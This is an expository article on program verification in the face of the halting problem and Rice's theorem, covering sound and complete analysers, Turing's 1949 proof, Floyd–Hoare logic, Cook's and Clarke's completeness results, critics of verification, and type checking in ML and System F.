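# Program verification and static analysis despite the halting problem and Rice's theorem

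## What the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out

Program verification is the attempt to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. For example, a sorting routine must return its input in order, and a flight controller must never divide by zero. Static analysis is the automatic side of this work. A static analyser reads a program's text without running it and draws conclusions about all its possible runs, whereas a test covers only the runs that someone thought to try. Compilers use static analysis to speed programs up, and programmers use it to find errors.

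Two theorems limit what any tool for verifying or analyzing programs can do. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. This result, the undecidability of the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University in 1951 and published in 1953, extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. The people who built today's verification tools knew both theorems well. The theorems rule out an algorithm that answers such a question correctly for every program, but they don't rule out verifying particular programs. People nevertheless cite them as if they showed that nobody can verify software at all, and some writers extend the claim to the alignment of AI systems.

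### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. It is undecidable, which means that no algorithm always halts with the right answer for every program and input. Many instances are easy. A program that prints one word and then ends halts, and a program that consists of an empty endless loop does not. Other instances are as hard as open problems in mathematics. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false.

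The proof now standard in textbooks is short. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give it in essentially these steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program H which takes the text of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and always outputs correctly whether p halts on x.
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols like any other, so one program can take another's text, or its own, as input.
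3. Use H to build a new program q. On input p, q first calls H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text. If H outputs "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", q stops at once.
4. Now run q on the text of q. If H outputs "halts" for this case, q loops for ever and H was wrong. If H outputs "runs for ever", q stops and H was wrong again.

So no such H exists. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with all programs down the side and their texts in the same order along the top, q is built to differ from every row at the cell where the program meets its own text, and those cells form the table's diagonal.

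For any candidate H that always finishes, the argument constructs a specific program and input on which H fails. A programmer can add that case to H as an exception, but the same argument then constructs another program and input on which the amended H fails.

Strictly speaking, this proof is not Turing's. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described machines that were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and the word "halt" does not occur in the paper. He proved that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine ever prints a given symbol, such as 0 (the printing problem). He first showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine prints infinitely many digits, and then that a machine that solved the printing problem could be used to determine this. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the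 printing problem and the halting problem are easily converted into each other, because a program can be modified to print a special symbol just before it halts, or to halt as soon as it prints one. They find the familiar argument about halting in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the phrase "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book, and they conclude that Turing "essentially proved" the undecidability of the halting problem.

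### Semi-decidable questions

Running a program can show that it halts, but cannot show that it never will, since a program still running after a year might halt tomorrow. Halting is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure answers "yes" in finite time whenever the program halts, and otherwise never answers "yes" but may run forever. The teaching text *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* calls such a procedure a recognition method and reserves "decision method" for one that always halts.

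The opposite property, running for ever, is not even semi-decidable. If it were, one could alternate between steps of the procedure that confirms halting and steps of the procedure that confirms running for ever. One of the two would eventually return a result, which would decide the halting problem.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program depends only on what the program computes. If two programs give the same result on every input, counting running forever as a result, then either both have the property or neither does. "Outputs the square of its input" and "halts on input 0" are semantic. "Never divides by zero" is also semantic if stopping with a division error counts as a possible result. "Has fewer than a hundred lines" is not semantic. Less obviously, neither is "halts on input 0 within a thousand steps", because two programs can compute the same function at different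 speeds. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable in any Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express every algorithm. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated the result in terms of sets of numbers that a program can list. He took this to mean that no effective general method exists for extracting any information at all about such a set from the program that lists it.

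The proof turns a decision procedure for the property into one for halting. Suppose an algorithm D can decide whether any given program has the property "never divides by zero". Let P be any program and x any input. We want to decide whether P halts on x.

Let P′ be a version of P that stops wherever P would divide by zero. Since a division by zero would have stopped P anyway, P′ halts on x exactly when P does, and P′ never divides by zero. Classroom versions of the proof often skip this step, which leaves a gap because P might itself divide by zero. Now let T be a program that ignores its own input, runs P′ on x and, if that run ends, computes 1/0. T divides by zero exactly when P halts on x, so D's answer for T settles whether P halts on x. This only requires writing T and giving it to D, not running it. Since no algorithm settles halting for every P and x, D cannot exist.

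Little in this argument depends on division. Suppose the empty endless loop has some non-trivial semantic property, and let B be a program that lacks it. Let T be a program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then behaves as B. If P halts on x, T computes what B computes and so lacks the property. Otherwise T computes nothing, like the endless loop, and so has the property. (If the endless loop lacks the property, we choose a B that has it.) The argument uses both conditions of the theorem. Non-triviality guarantees that a suitable B exists, and because the property is semantic, T and B must agree on it when they compute the same thing, even though their texts differ.

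Rice also proved that a non-trivial semantic property is not even semi-decidable if the endless loop has it. "Never divides by zero" is such a property. The presence of the error is semi-decidable, because a search can run the program on the first input for one step, then on the first two inputs for two steps each, and so on, until it reaches any run that divides by zero. No procedure can confirm the absence of the error for every error-free program. If one existed, applying it to T would confirm that P runs for ever.

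### What the theorems leave open

Undecidability applies to infinite families of questions. For one fixed program and one fixed input, an algorithm that gives the right answer trivially exists, since it is either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", though someone still has to prove which. Rice noted this right after his strong interpretation of his theorem: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." Turing had similarly thought it possible to work out any given number of cases of his own undecidable problem, "but not by a uniform process". In 1949, Turing proved a particular program correct by hand.

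No system of axioms and rules that proves only true statements about programs can prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all the system's proofs, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. This does not imply that the system fails on the programs people care about.

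A tool may also output "I don't know". *What is static program analysis?*, an introduction to the subject, notes that the halting problem becomes solvable if this output is permitted, since a tool could always give it. The diagonal argument then no longer produces a contradiction. Let H have three outputs, "halts", "runs for ever" and "unknown", and let q loop if H outputs "halts" and stop otherwise. When q is run on its own text, "halts" would be wrong because q would then loop, and "runs for ever" would be wrong because q would then stop. An H that never errs must therefore output "unknown", in which case q halts and H has failed to recognise that it does.

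Rice's theorem does not apply to questions about a program's text. An algorithm can easily decide, for example, whether a program contains any instruction that divides, and a program without one never divides by zero. A decidable property of the text can therefore guarantee an undecidable property of the behaviour, but a checker that relies on it rejects many safe programs that contain divisions.

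Another option is to restrict the language. In a total language, every accepted program halts on every input, so the halting question is settled, but other questions remain undecidable. Rice showed that this is true of non-trivial properties of the set of a program's outputs, even when every program in question is sure to halt, and even for the primitive recursive functions, which can be computed with loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. A small change to T shows why. Let it take a number n, run P′ on x for at most n steps, and compute 1/0 if P′ has halted by then. This program always stops, but it divides by zero for some n if and only if P halts on x. A question about one given input, such as whether the program outputs 0 on input 0, does become decidable, since one can run the program to find out.

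Neither theorem rules out checking a proof. A formal proof is a finite text in which each line must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof checker is a small program that goes through the lines, and it always finishes with the right answer. Undecidability limits the search for a proof. A person may find one, or a search program may, though it is not guaranteed to succeed. Neither has to be trusted, because the checker tests the proof itself.

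### Sound, complete and guaranteed to finish

A program is "safe" here if it has the property its specification demands. A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe program safe, complete if it calls every safe program safe, and guaranteed to finish if it stops with some output on every program. The lecture notes *Static Analysis* list these three as the requirements for a perfect analyser. A verifier that met all three would always finish and would output "safe" for exactly the safe programs. It would therefore be a decision procedure for safety, which Rice's theorem rules out for every general-purpose language and every non-trivial semantic notion of safety.

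A verifier can easily achieve any two of soundness, completeness, and guaranteed termination, but the easiest ways to do so are worthless. A verifier that outputs "unknown" on every program is sound and always finishes, and one that outputs "safe" on every program is complete and always finishes. If "safe" means "halts on input 0", a verifier that runs the program on input 0 and outputs "safe" when it halts is sound and complete, but it may never finish.

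For a property like "never divides by zero", no verifier can be both sound and complete, even if it is allowed to run forever on some programs. Such a verifier would output "safe" on exactly the error-free programs, which would make error-freedom semi-decidable, and it is not. The common slogan that designers may pick any two of soundness, completeness and termination is therefore false for such properties. The closest alternative is a search that reports only real errors and runs forever without output when there are none. A sound verifier for such a property must leave some safe programs unconfirmed, however much time it has. In practice, it often does so by raising a false alarm, which is a warning about an error that cannot occur in any run of the program.

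Researchers use the word "sound" in opposite ways for verifiers and bug-finders. In logic, a system is sound if everything it proves is true. A verifier reports that a program is safe, so a sound verifier misses no errors. A bug-finder reports that a program has an error, so it is sound if it raises no false alarms, even if it misses any number of errors. Kalhauge notes in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course at the Technical University of Denmark, that a sound analysis that rejects faulty programs is the same as a complete analysis that finds faults. Kalhauge prefers the terms "may" analysis, which covers every possible run and perhaps some impossible ones, and "must" analysis, which covers only runs that can happen.

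Working tools sometimes give up more than the theorem requires. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto that Kalhauge quotes, states that virtually all published whole-program analyses are unsound when applied to real languages, because they don't treat common language features conservatively.

### Real computers are finite

Both theorems concern idealised machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states. If it works deterministically and without outside input, then after 2^M steps it has either stopped or repeated a state, and if it has repeated a state, it will cycle for ever. Running it for that many steps therefore determines whether it halts and whether it ever divides by zero, so both questions are decidable for such machines.

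The objection is logically correct but has little practical value, because even a small memory has too many states to check. One kilobyte is 8,192 bits, and the number of its possible states has 2,467 digits. A checker that had visited a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would by now have exhausted the states of a memory of only about 118 bits. The diagonal argument also applies when running time is bounded. Suppose H predicts whether programs halt within n steps, and always finishes well within n steps itself. A program q built from H, when run on its own text, can run H and still have time to do the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about q. A correct H must therefore sometimes take about as long as the runs it predicts, or longer.

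When a program has finitely many states, the obstacle is worst-case hardness rather than undecidability. Some instances require too much computation to solve in practice, but the ones engineers meet may be tractable. A tool need not visit states one at a time if it can reason about huge sets of them together.

### Finding an assertion and checking one

Real analysers mostly output statements about a program, such as "the result lies between 1 and 5", rather than answer a single yes-or-no question. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) extended Rice's theorem to such tools. They start from a domain of assertions, which is a set of statements about programs with an algorithm for deciding whether one statement implies another. An analyser takes a program and outputs one assertion from the domain. A verifier takes a program and an assertion and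 outputs "true" or "don't know". Both must always finish. A sound analyser is precise if it always outputs the strongest true assertion in the domain, and a sound verifier is precise if it confirms every true assertion.

For domains of semantic assertions, a sound analyser is precise only if the domain is trivial, meaning that each of its assertions is true of all programs or of none. The proof is that a precise analyser, together with the algorithm for implication, would decide every assertion in the domain, which Rice's theorem rules out unless the domain is trivial. The same holds for verifiers that confirm at least one assertion about each program and also confirm whatever a confirmed assertion implies.

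It follows that a non-trivial semantic domain has no best sound analyser. If a sound analyser misses a true assertion about some program, a developer can add that program and assertion to the tool as a special case. The new tool is still sound and does better on that program, and such improvements can continue without end. I see this as more than a negative result, because it also describes how such tools get better, one class of programs after another.

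Cousot and colleagues then compare verifiers with analysers. An analyser always yields an equally powerful verifier: run it on the program and check whether its output implies the assertion. A verifier yields an equally powerful analyser if the domain is finite, since one can try every assertion and keep the strongest that the verifier confirms. (The verifier must also confirm the conjunction of any two assertions it confirms, where the domain contains it.) For infinite domains, there may be no equally powerful analyser. Their example is the domain of assertions "halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, plus one assertion that is always true. A verifier can check each step bound by running the program for n steps. An equally powerful analyser would have to output the exact number of steps for each program that halts on input 0, and the always-true assertion for each program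 that does not. This would decide halting on input 0, so no such analyser exists. The verifier is still precise, which Rice's theorem allows because step counts are not semantic.

The theorem's wording covers every infinite domain, which is too strong, because the proof produces only one. The general claim fails for an infinite domain whose assertions are all true of every program, since an analyser can output any of them. The proof's domain does show that no recipe turns checkers into equally good finders for infinite domains in general. When a domain contains an assertion that is true of every program, the difficulty is finding a true assertion strong enough to be useful. Loop invariants, statements that hold every time a run reaches the head of the loop, also come from an infinite domain, and many verification methods rely on a person to find them and use the machine only to check them.

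## Floyd–Hoare logic: a person supplies the invariants

Thirteen years after his undecidability result, Turing wrote one of the first proofs that a program is correct. He presented it on 24 June 1949 in a talk, "Checking a large routine", at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/8*. He proposed that the programmer write down assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points of the program, and that a second person, the checker, verify them one by one. In the 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned this idea into a formal method, now called Floyd–Hoare logic. A person still supplies the key assertions, but a machine can do most of the checking.

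### Turing's factorial routine

Leroy's (2021) Collège de France lecture *How can we reason about software?* reproduces Turing's text, which opens with long addition. A checker who sees five four-digit numbers and only their sum must redo the whole calculation in one sitting because of the carries. If the page also shows each column's total, the checker can verify the columns separately.

Turing's example computes the factorial n! = 1 × 2 × … × n on a machine that can add but not multiply. He drew a flowchart, because he thought no programming notation was widely enough known. In a modern notation, and slightly rearranged, the routine is:

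```
r := 1; u := 1
while r < n do
    v := u; s := 1
    while s ≤ r do
        u := u + v; s := s + 1
    r := r + 1
```

The inner loop adds r copies of r! to r!, which gives (r + 1)!. For n = 4, the value of u at the head of the outer loop is 1, then 2, 6 and 24.

The proof needs one invariant for each loop:

- At the head of the outer loop, u = r! and 1 ≤ r ≤ n.
- At the head of the inner loop, v = r!, u = s × r!, 1 ≤ s ≤ r + 1 and r < n.

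The outer invariant holds at the start (for n ≥ 1), since 1! = 1. On entry to the inner loop, v and u both equal r! and s is 1, so the inner invariant holds too. Each inner pass changes u from s × r! to (s + 1) × r! and then raises s by 1, which makes u = s × r! true again. The inner loop ends when s = r + 1, so u = (r + 1) × r! = (r + 1)!, and raising r by 1 restores the outer invariant. The outer loop ends when r = n, so u = n!. This argument treats each short stretch of code separately, as the checker of the addition treats each column, without following a whole run of the program.

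Turing wrote his assertions as a table, with a column for each lettered point of the flowchart. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, point out that he did not explicitly state invariants for the two loops, although his table contains the same equations.

He also asked the programmer for a quantity, now called a ranking function, that keeps decreasing until the machine stops. Here n − r falls with every outer pass and r + 1 − s with every inner pass, and neither can fall below zero, so both loops end. Turing combined two similar quantities into one number for the whole flowchart, 2^80(n − r) + 2^40(r − s) + k, where k marks the position in the chart. Read literally, this number does not always fall. When r reaches 3 and the routine resets s to 1, r − s rises to 2 while n − r stays the same. Separate ranking functions for the two loops avoid this problem. In *Proof from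 Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre uses them in a version for Why3, a modern verification tool.

The proof covers only what the assertions state. The routine also computes 0! correctly, but Turing's assertions do not prove it. He mentioned that the result must be less than 2^40 to fit in the machine's memory, but then ignored this condition. On a 40-bit machine, the routine would therefore be correct only up to n = 14.

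The talk had little success. Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist in the audience, objected to Turing's use of the word "induction" for repetition. In *A large routine*, Wiedijk (2016) calls this criticism "clearly absurd" from a modern point of view, since the argument is an induction on the number of passes.

### Floyd's assertions and Hoare's rules

In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) gave the method a formal basis. He attached a logical formula to each connection between commands in a flowchart. For each type of command, he defined a verification condition, a statement of pure logic that must hold for the formula before the command to guarantee the formula after it. If all the conditions hold and the first formula is true at the start, then by induction on the number of commands executed, every formula is true whenever a run reaches it.

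The programmer does not have to write all these formulas. Given the formula before an assignment or a test, a machine can calculate the strongest formula that must hold after it. Floyd observed that this procedure can fill in the whole flowchart if the programmer labels the entrances and at least one connection in every loop. A theorem-proving program could then try to prove the conditions. Without a label in a loop, the machine would keep calculating formulas around the loop and never reach a final one.

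Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the same treatment to program text instead of flowcharts. In today's notation, {P} S {Q} means that if assertion P holds before program S starts, then Q holds when S ends. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. His system has four main rules:

- Assignment: {P with t in place of x} x := t {P}.
- Sequence: from {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, infer {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.
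- Loop: from {P and B} S {P}, infer {P} while B do S {P and not B}.
- Consequence: from {P} S {Q}, infer {P′} S {Q′} whenever P′ implies P and Q implies Q′.

The assignment rule works backwards from the postcondition to the precondition. For x > 5 to hold after x := x + 1, the assertion x + 1 > 5 must hold before it. In the loop rule, P is the invariant.

Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, where all variables are whole numbers from 0 up:

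```
r := x; q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y; q := 1 + q
```

The invariant is x = r + y × q. To check that one pass of the loop preserves it, we work backwards from the end of the pass, substituting at each assignment. Before q := 1 + q, the assertion must be x = r + y × (1 + q). Before r := r − y, it must be x = (r − y) + y × (1 + q), which simplifies to the invariant. The loop rule then yields x = r + y × q and r < y at the end, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. Hoare's full proof takes twelve lines.

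### Partial and total correctness

Hoare's proof places no condition on y, but if y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r for ever. The proof is still correct because it establishes only partial correctness, which means that if a run starts in a state satisfying P and halts, its final state satisfies Q. Total correctness also requires every run that starts in a state satisfying P to halt. A program that never halts is partially correct for every specification, even one whose postcondition is "false", so {true} S {false} means that S runs for ever from every starting state.

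To prove total correctness, one adds a ranking function to the loop rule. In the division program, r can serve as the ranking function if the precondition includes y > 0, because each pass then lowers r by at least 1. Floyd allowed ranking functions with values in any well-ordered set, meaning one in which no sequence can decrease forever. For nested loops, for example, the values can be pairs of whole numbers, compared by their first members and then, if those are equal, by their second.

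Floyd acknowledged that such proofs lack security against endless loops, a limit he called partly "intrinsic". His example was a program that searches for a proof of any formula it receives. Nobody can guarantee that such a program will halt on every input "without a fundamental loss of power". But he added that most correct programs can be proved to terminate. Hoare left termination out of his rules. Apart from proofs that loops end, he thought it better to prove conditional correctness and rely on the computer to warn when a run exceeded its memory or time limits.

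### Finding an invariant is the undecidable part

Once every loop has an invariant, the rest of a partial-correctness proof is routine. Substituting backwards turns the program into a finite list of implications that contain no program code. Whether a machine can decide them depends on the language of the assertions. If programs and assertions only add, subtract and compare whole numbers, an algorithm that Mojżesz Presburger found in 1929 decides every such implication. Programs of this kind can still express every algorithm, so finding the invariants must be the undecidable part.

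A diagonal argument shows this directly. Suppose an algorithm F could decide, for every program started in a fixed state, whether invariants in this limited language prove that the program never halts. Then we could build a program q that runs F on q's own text, halts if F outputs "yes", and enters a loop that changes nothing if F outputs "no". F cannot exist, because either answer would be wrong. A "yes" would be wrong because no true invariant can prove that a halting program never halts. A "no" would also be wrong, since q would then run for ever through only finitely many states, and listing the states that occur at the head of each loop would give invariants that prove it never halts.

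Whether suitable invariants exist is semi-decidable, since a machine can try all candidates in turn. A person who understands why the program works usually knows the invariant already or can work it out, so it is useful to have a person supply it.

### Cook's relative completeness

A richer assertion language can express more invariants, but it makes them harder to check. Apt and Olderog illustrate the difficulty with the statement {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment rule reduces it to 0 ≠ 1, but Hoare's rules include no arithmetic to prove that. Adding axioms for arithmetic does not fully solve the problem, because no proof system proves exactly the true statements about addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A program logic that relies on arithmetic must therefore be incomplete too.

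In 1978, Stephen Cook separated this kind of incompleteness from any weakness in the rules for programs. He assumed that an oracle supplies every true assertion. He also assumed that the assertion language is expressive, meaning that for every precondition and program, some assertion describes exactly the states in which the program can end. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules are enough to prove every true partial-correctness statement about programs built from assignments, sequences, tests and while loops. Logicians call this relative completeness.

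The main difficulty in the proof is showing that a suitable invariant always exists. Apt and Olderog describe a simple choice due to Edmund Clarke. For a loop with postcondition Q, let R be the assertion "if the loop, started from here, ever ends, then Q holds at the end". If R holds before a pass of the loop, it holds afterwards, and when the loop condition is false, R is equivalent to Q. In full arithmetic, a machine can write R down for any loop by encoding whole runs as numbers. This does not help anyone verify the program, because they must still check that the precondition implies R, which restates the original question and is undecidable. A useful invariant has to be simpler than the behaviour it summarises, and Cook's theorem does not guarantee that one exists.

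### Clarke's incompleteness theorem

Cook's result holds for simple languages, but Clarke proved in his 1976 Cornell thesis, and in papers of 1977 and 1979, that some combinations of features programmers use admit no sound Hoare logic that is complete even in Cook's sense. One such combination is recursive procedures, which call themselves, and coroutines, which pass control back and forth and resume where they left off.

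The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose every variable holds only 0 or 1. An algorithm can then decide whether any assertion is true by trying all cases, so supplying the logic with all true assertions adds nothing that a machine could not compute. A complete logic would prove {true} S {false} for every program S that never halts. An algorithm could therefore decide whether S ever halts by searching for this proof while running S from each possible setting of its finitely many variables.

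This is no contradiction for simple while programs, since a program with finitely many two-valued variables has finitely many states. Recursion and coroutines together remove that limit. Each coroutine keeps its own stack of unfinished procedure calls, which can grow without bound. Two stacks can simulate a Turing machine, with one holding the tape to the left of the reading head and the other the tape to the right. Halting is therefore undecidable for these programs even though every variable is a single bit, so the complete logic cannot exist.

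Clarke's other example comes from Algol 60, an influential early programming language. It combines recursive procedures that take procedures as parameters with nested procedures, global variables and the usual rule that a name refers to the declaration around it in the text. He also described restricted forms of both constructs for which complete logics exist. A language designer can therefore regain completeness by giving up some convenience. The theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct in the full language.

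In 1981 Clarke and his student Allen Emerson proposed model checking, which automatically examines all states of a finite-state system. In the memoir that opens Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008), Clarke mentions his thesis on Hoare logic and writes that he was "quite skeptical about the scalability of hand constructed proofs". He was concerned with concurrent programs, whose errors are hard to reproduce in tests. In his recollections, he does not cite the incompleteness theorem as a reason for turning to model checking. Emerson likewise said in an interview in Communications of the ACM that the idea was to avoid having people construct proofs.

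In his slides for a 2006 talk, *The Birth of Model Checking*, Clarke does connect model checking to another part of his thesis, where he characterised invariants as fixed points, meaning solutions of an equation in which the unknown appears on both sides. For the loop "while B do S" with postcondition Q, the invariant R holds exactly if either B is false and Q holds, or B is true and R holds again after any pass of S that ends. If the program has finitely many states, a machine can solve this equation. It starts with the set of all states, removes every state that violates the condition, and repeats the removal until nothing changes. The remaining set is R, so no person has to supply the invariant for such a program.

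### The attack of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published the best-known attack on program verification, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Floyd had credited Perlis and Saul Gorn with the ideas behind his own verification method.

The three argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to one another, simplified it and used it in other work, not because somebody has derived it from axioms. Published proofs often contain errors, and this social process finds many of them. Proofs of programs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody would read them with the same care. They thought an automatic verifier would not help, because a programmer who received thousands of lines of unreadable proof and the word "verified" would have little reason for confidence. They also objected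 that the specifications of real software are long, change often and start from informal wishes that no proof can capture.

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, called an earlier version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport, who worked on proofs of concurrent programs, answered that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct. Lamport was right about what makes a theorem true, but the three authors were asking why anyone should believe that a long proof has no mistakes. Turing's slip in his decreasing quantity shows that this concern is reasonable even for a very small program.

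A proof checker is a better answer, because people then need to scrutinise only the checker, which can be used for many proofs. But the proofs must be detailed enough for a machine to check, and in 1979 hardly anyone could produce such proofs for large programs. The objection about specifications also remains, since a checker cannot determine whether a specification expresses what its writers wanted. The attack does not depend on undecidability. Even if an algorithm could decide every question about programs, people would still have to trust the software that ran it and the specification they gave it.

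### Fetzer's attack

James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, made a different objection in 1988 in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. A proof concerns an abstract object, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine, while a program running on a computer is a physical process. Observation can support the claim that the computer behaves like the idealised machine, but logic cannot prove it. Fetzer concluded that verification can never guarantee the performance of a physical system.

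Ten computer scientists condemned the article in a joint letter the following year. Their main complaint was that it attacked a claim that people working on verification did not make. Hoare's 1969 paper partly supports them. He required the implementation to conform to the axioms used in the proof. Even if the program, compiler and hardware design were all proved correct, he expected confidence to be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". But the same paper opens with the claim that all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" can in principle be found by deduction from its text, which, taken literally, is the view Fetzer rejected.

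Fetzer's distinction is correct, and it applies to every use of mathematics in engineering. An engineer who calculates the load a bridge can carry also assumes that the steel has its stated strength. A proof narrows the possible causes of failure to a wrong specification, a false assumption about the machine or an error in the proof itself. Undecidability is again irrelevant, since the objection applies equally to a program whose correctness is easy to decide.

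### Effects on research and funding

It is hard to tell whether these papers reduced the field's funding. Even if grants fell after 1979, the disappointing record of hand proofs could also explain it. The interview in Communications of the ACM mentions 15-page papers that proved half a page of program correct. Clarke recalls there that formal-methods research in the 1980s still usually meant verifying tricky programs of fewer than 50 lines with pen and paper. This suggests that the 1979 attack did not stop such work or change its style much.

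The US Department of Defense, a large sponsor, remained interested in verification. Its 1983 criteria for secure computer systems required formal verification of a system's design for the highest class. In 1981 Clarke and Emerson had agreed with the critics that constructing proofs was tedious and demanded a good deal of ingenuity, but they responded by giving more of the work to the machine.

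## Type checkers: ML and Rust

The type checker is the form of program verification that most programmers use. It runs whenever they compile a program, and it doesn't require them to write loop invariants. A type is a short assertion about the value of an expression, such as "a whole number" or "a function from whole numbers to text". A type system is a set of rules for assigning types to the parts of a program, and the type checker applies these rules to the program's text. If it accepts the program, certain errors cannot occur in any run. In simple languages this test is decidable but, as usual, it rejects some programs that would run without error.

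### A safe program that the checker rejects

The expression `(if true then 1 else "one") + 1` always evaluates to 2, because the second branch never runs. The checker for ML, a language that Robin Milner and colleagues developed in Edinburgh in the 1970s, rejects it because of the rule for conditionals. With "d : T" for "d has type T", the rule is:

- From c : bool, d : T and e : T, infer (if c then d else e) : T.

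Both branches must have the same type T, and no such T exists for 1 and "one".

A language designer could add an exception for the literal condition "true", but a condition can be any computation. No set of exceptions can cover every case, because Rice's theorem applies to "never causes a type error" as it does to "never divides by zero".

### Milner's theorem

In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), Milner proved that ML's approach is sound for a small core language with functions, conditionals, recursion and local definitions. He gave every failed computation the special value "wrong". A computation in this language can fail only when a condition is neither true nor false, or when the program tries to apply something that is not a function.

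Milner then defined what it means for a value to have a type. A function has type A → B if it returns a value of type B whenever its argument has type A. The value "wrong" has no type. He proved, by induction on the structure of the expression, that the value of a well-typed expression has the type the rules assign to the expression. The value is therefore never "wrong", or in Milner's phrase, well-typed programs cannot "go wrong".

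Despite the slogan, the guarantee does not cover termination or every runtime error. In Milner's definition, a computation that runs forever has every type, so a well-typed program may never halt, just as a partially correct one may not. A well-typed ML program can also stop with an error if it takes the first element of an empty list, because the types do not exclude that error.

### Progress and preservation

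Milner noted that his proof becomes harder once programs can assign new values to variables. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, introduced a method that copes better with such features. They described a run as a series of small steps, each of which rewrites the program into a simpler one. A type error is then an expression that is stuck, such as 1 + "one", which is not a finished value and to which no rewriting step applies. The proof has two parts, which Kavvos, in *Type Safety*, a set of lecture notes, states in essentially this form:

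- Preservation: if e has type T and one step turns e into e′, then e′ has type T.
- Progress: if e has type T, then either e is a finished value or it can take a step.

For a well-typed conditional, progress holds because the condition has type bool. Either the condition can take a step, or it is already "true" or "false" and the conditional can step to one of its branches. Preservation holds because both branches have type T. The rule requires the branches to have the same type because the checker does not determine which branch will run, so it can only assign a type that fits both.

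The two lemmas make "the current expression has type T" an invariant of the whole run, so the argument resembles Floyd's induction over the steps of a flowchart. Floyd–Hoare logic requires new invariants for each program, whereas the two lemmas need to be proved only once for the language, and the result then holds for every program that the checker accepts. Wright and Felleisen proved them for the core of Standard ML, including exceptions.

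### Type inference by unification

ML programmers can leave out most types, because the compiler infers them. Milner's Algorithm W does this by unification, a method of solving equations between expressions that contain unknowns. Take a function that applies another function twice:

```
twice f x = f (f x)
```

1. Give f the unknown type a and x the unknown type b.
2. The inner call applies f to x, so a = b → c, where c is the unknown type of the result.
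3. The outer call applies f to that result, so a = c → d.
4. Both equations describe a, so b → c = c → d, and therefore b = c and c = d.

`twice` therefore takes a function of type b → b and a value of type b, and returns a value of type b. No equation restricts b further, so `twice` works for numbers, text or any other type. Such functions are called polymorphic.

Some equations have no solution. If a function applies its argument f to itself, the equation is a = a → b, and no finite type satisfies it. Milner gave a pair of expressions that shows what this costs. In a notation where `fun x -> x` is the function that returns its argument unchanged, they are:

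```
let i = (fun x -> x) in i i
(fun i -> i i) (fun x -> x)
```

Both programs apply this function to itself and get the same function back. ML accepts the first because each use of a locally defined name can have its own version of the type, and rejects the second because a function's parameter must have one type throughout. Since the programs compute the same thing but only one is well typed, being well typed is not a semantic property, and Rice's theorem does not prevent an algorithm from deciding it.

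Milner proved that whatever Algorithm W accepts is well typed, and conjectured that it finds the most general type whenever one exists. Luis Damas and Milner confirmed the conjecture in 1982. The algorithm is therefore complete for the typing rules, so it rejects a safe program only when the rules give that program no type.

ML's inference always finishes, but it can take exponential time. A short chain of definitions shows how:

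```
f0 x = (x, x)
f1 x = f0 (f0 x)
f2 x = f1 (f1 x)
```

The result of f0 contains x twice, that of f1 four times and that of f2 sixteen times. If the chain continues to f5, the type of its result, written out in full, contains the type of x 4,294,967,296 times. A compiler can store each repeated part once, but even then the size doubles with each line. Harry Mairson proved in 1990 that every type-inference algorithm for ML takes exponential time on some programs. This hardly matters in practice because people don't write such chains. When Milner published his paper, his group had been using the checker for nearly two years, and he reported that it caught a significant proportion of programming errors.

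### Richer types and undecidable checks

Milner considered the main limitation of his system to be that a function's parameter cannot be polymorphic. For example, a function cannot take `reverse` as its argument and use it on both a list of numbers and a list of words. System F, which Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds invented independently in the early 1970s, removes this limitation. Every program that has a type in pure System F halts.

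Wells (1999), in *Typability and type checking in System F are equivalent and undecidable*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program without type annotations has a type in System F. He reduced semi-unification, a relative of unification already known to be undecidable, to type checking (whether a program has a given type), and then reduced type checking to typability (whether it has any type). The second reduction is intricate, and Dudenhefner (2021), in *The Undecidability of System F Typability and Type Checking for Reductionists*, objected that it makes the whole argument hard to survey.

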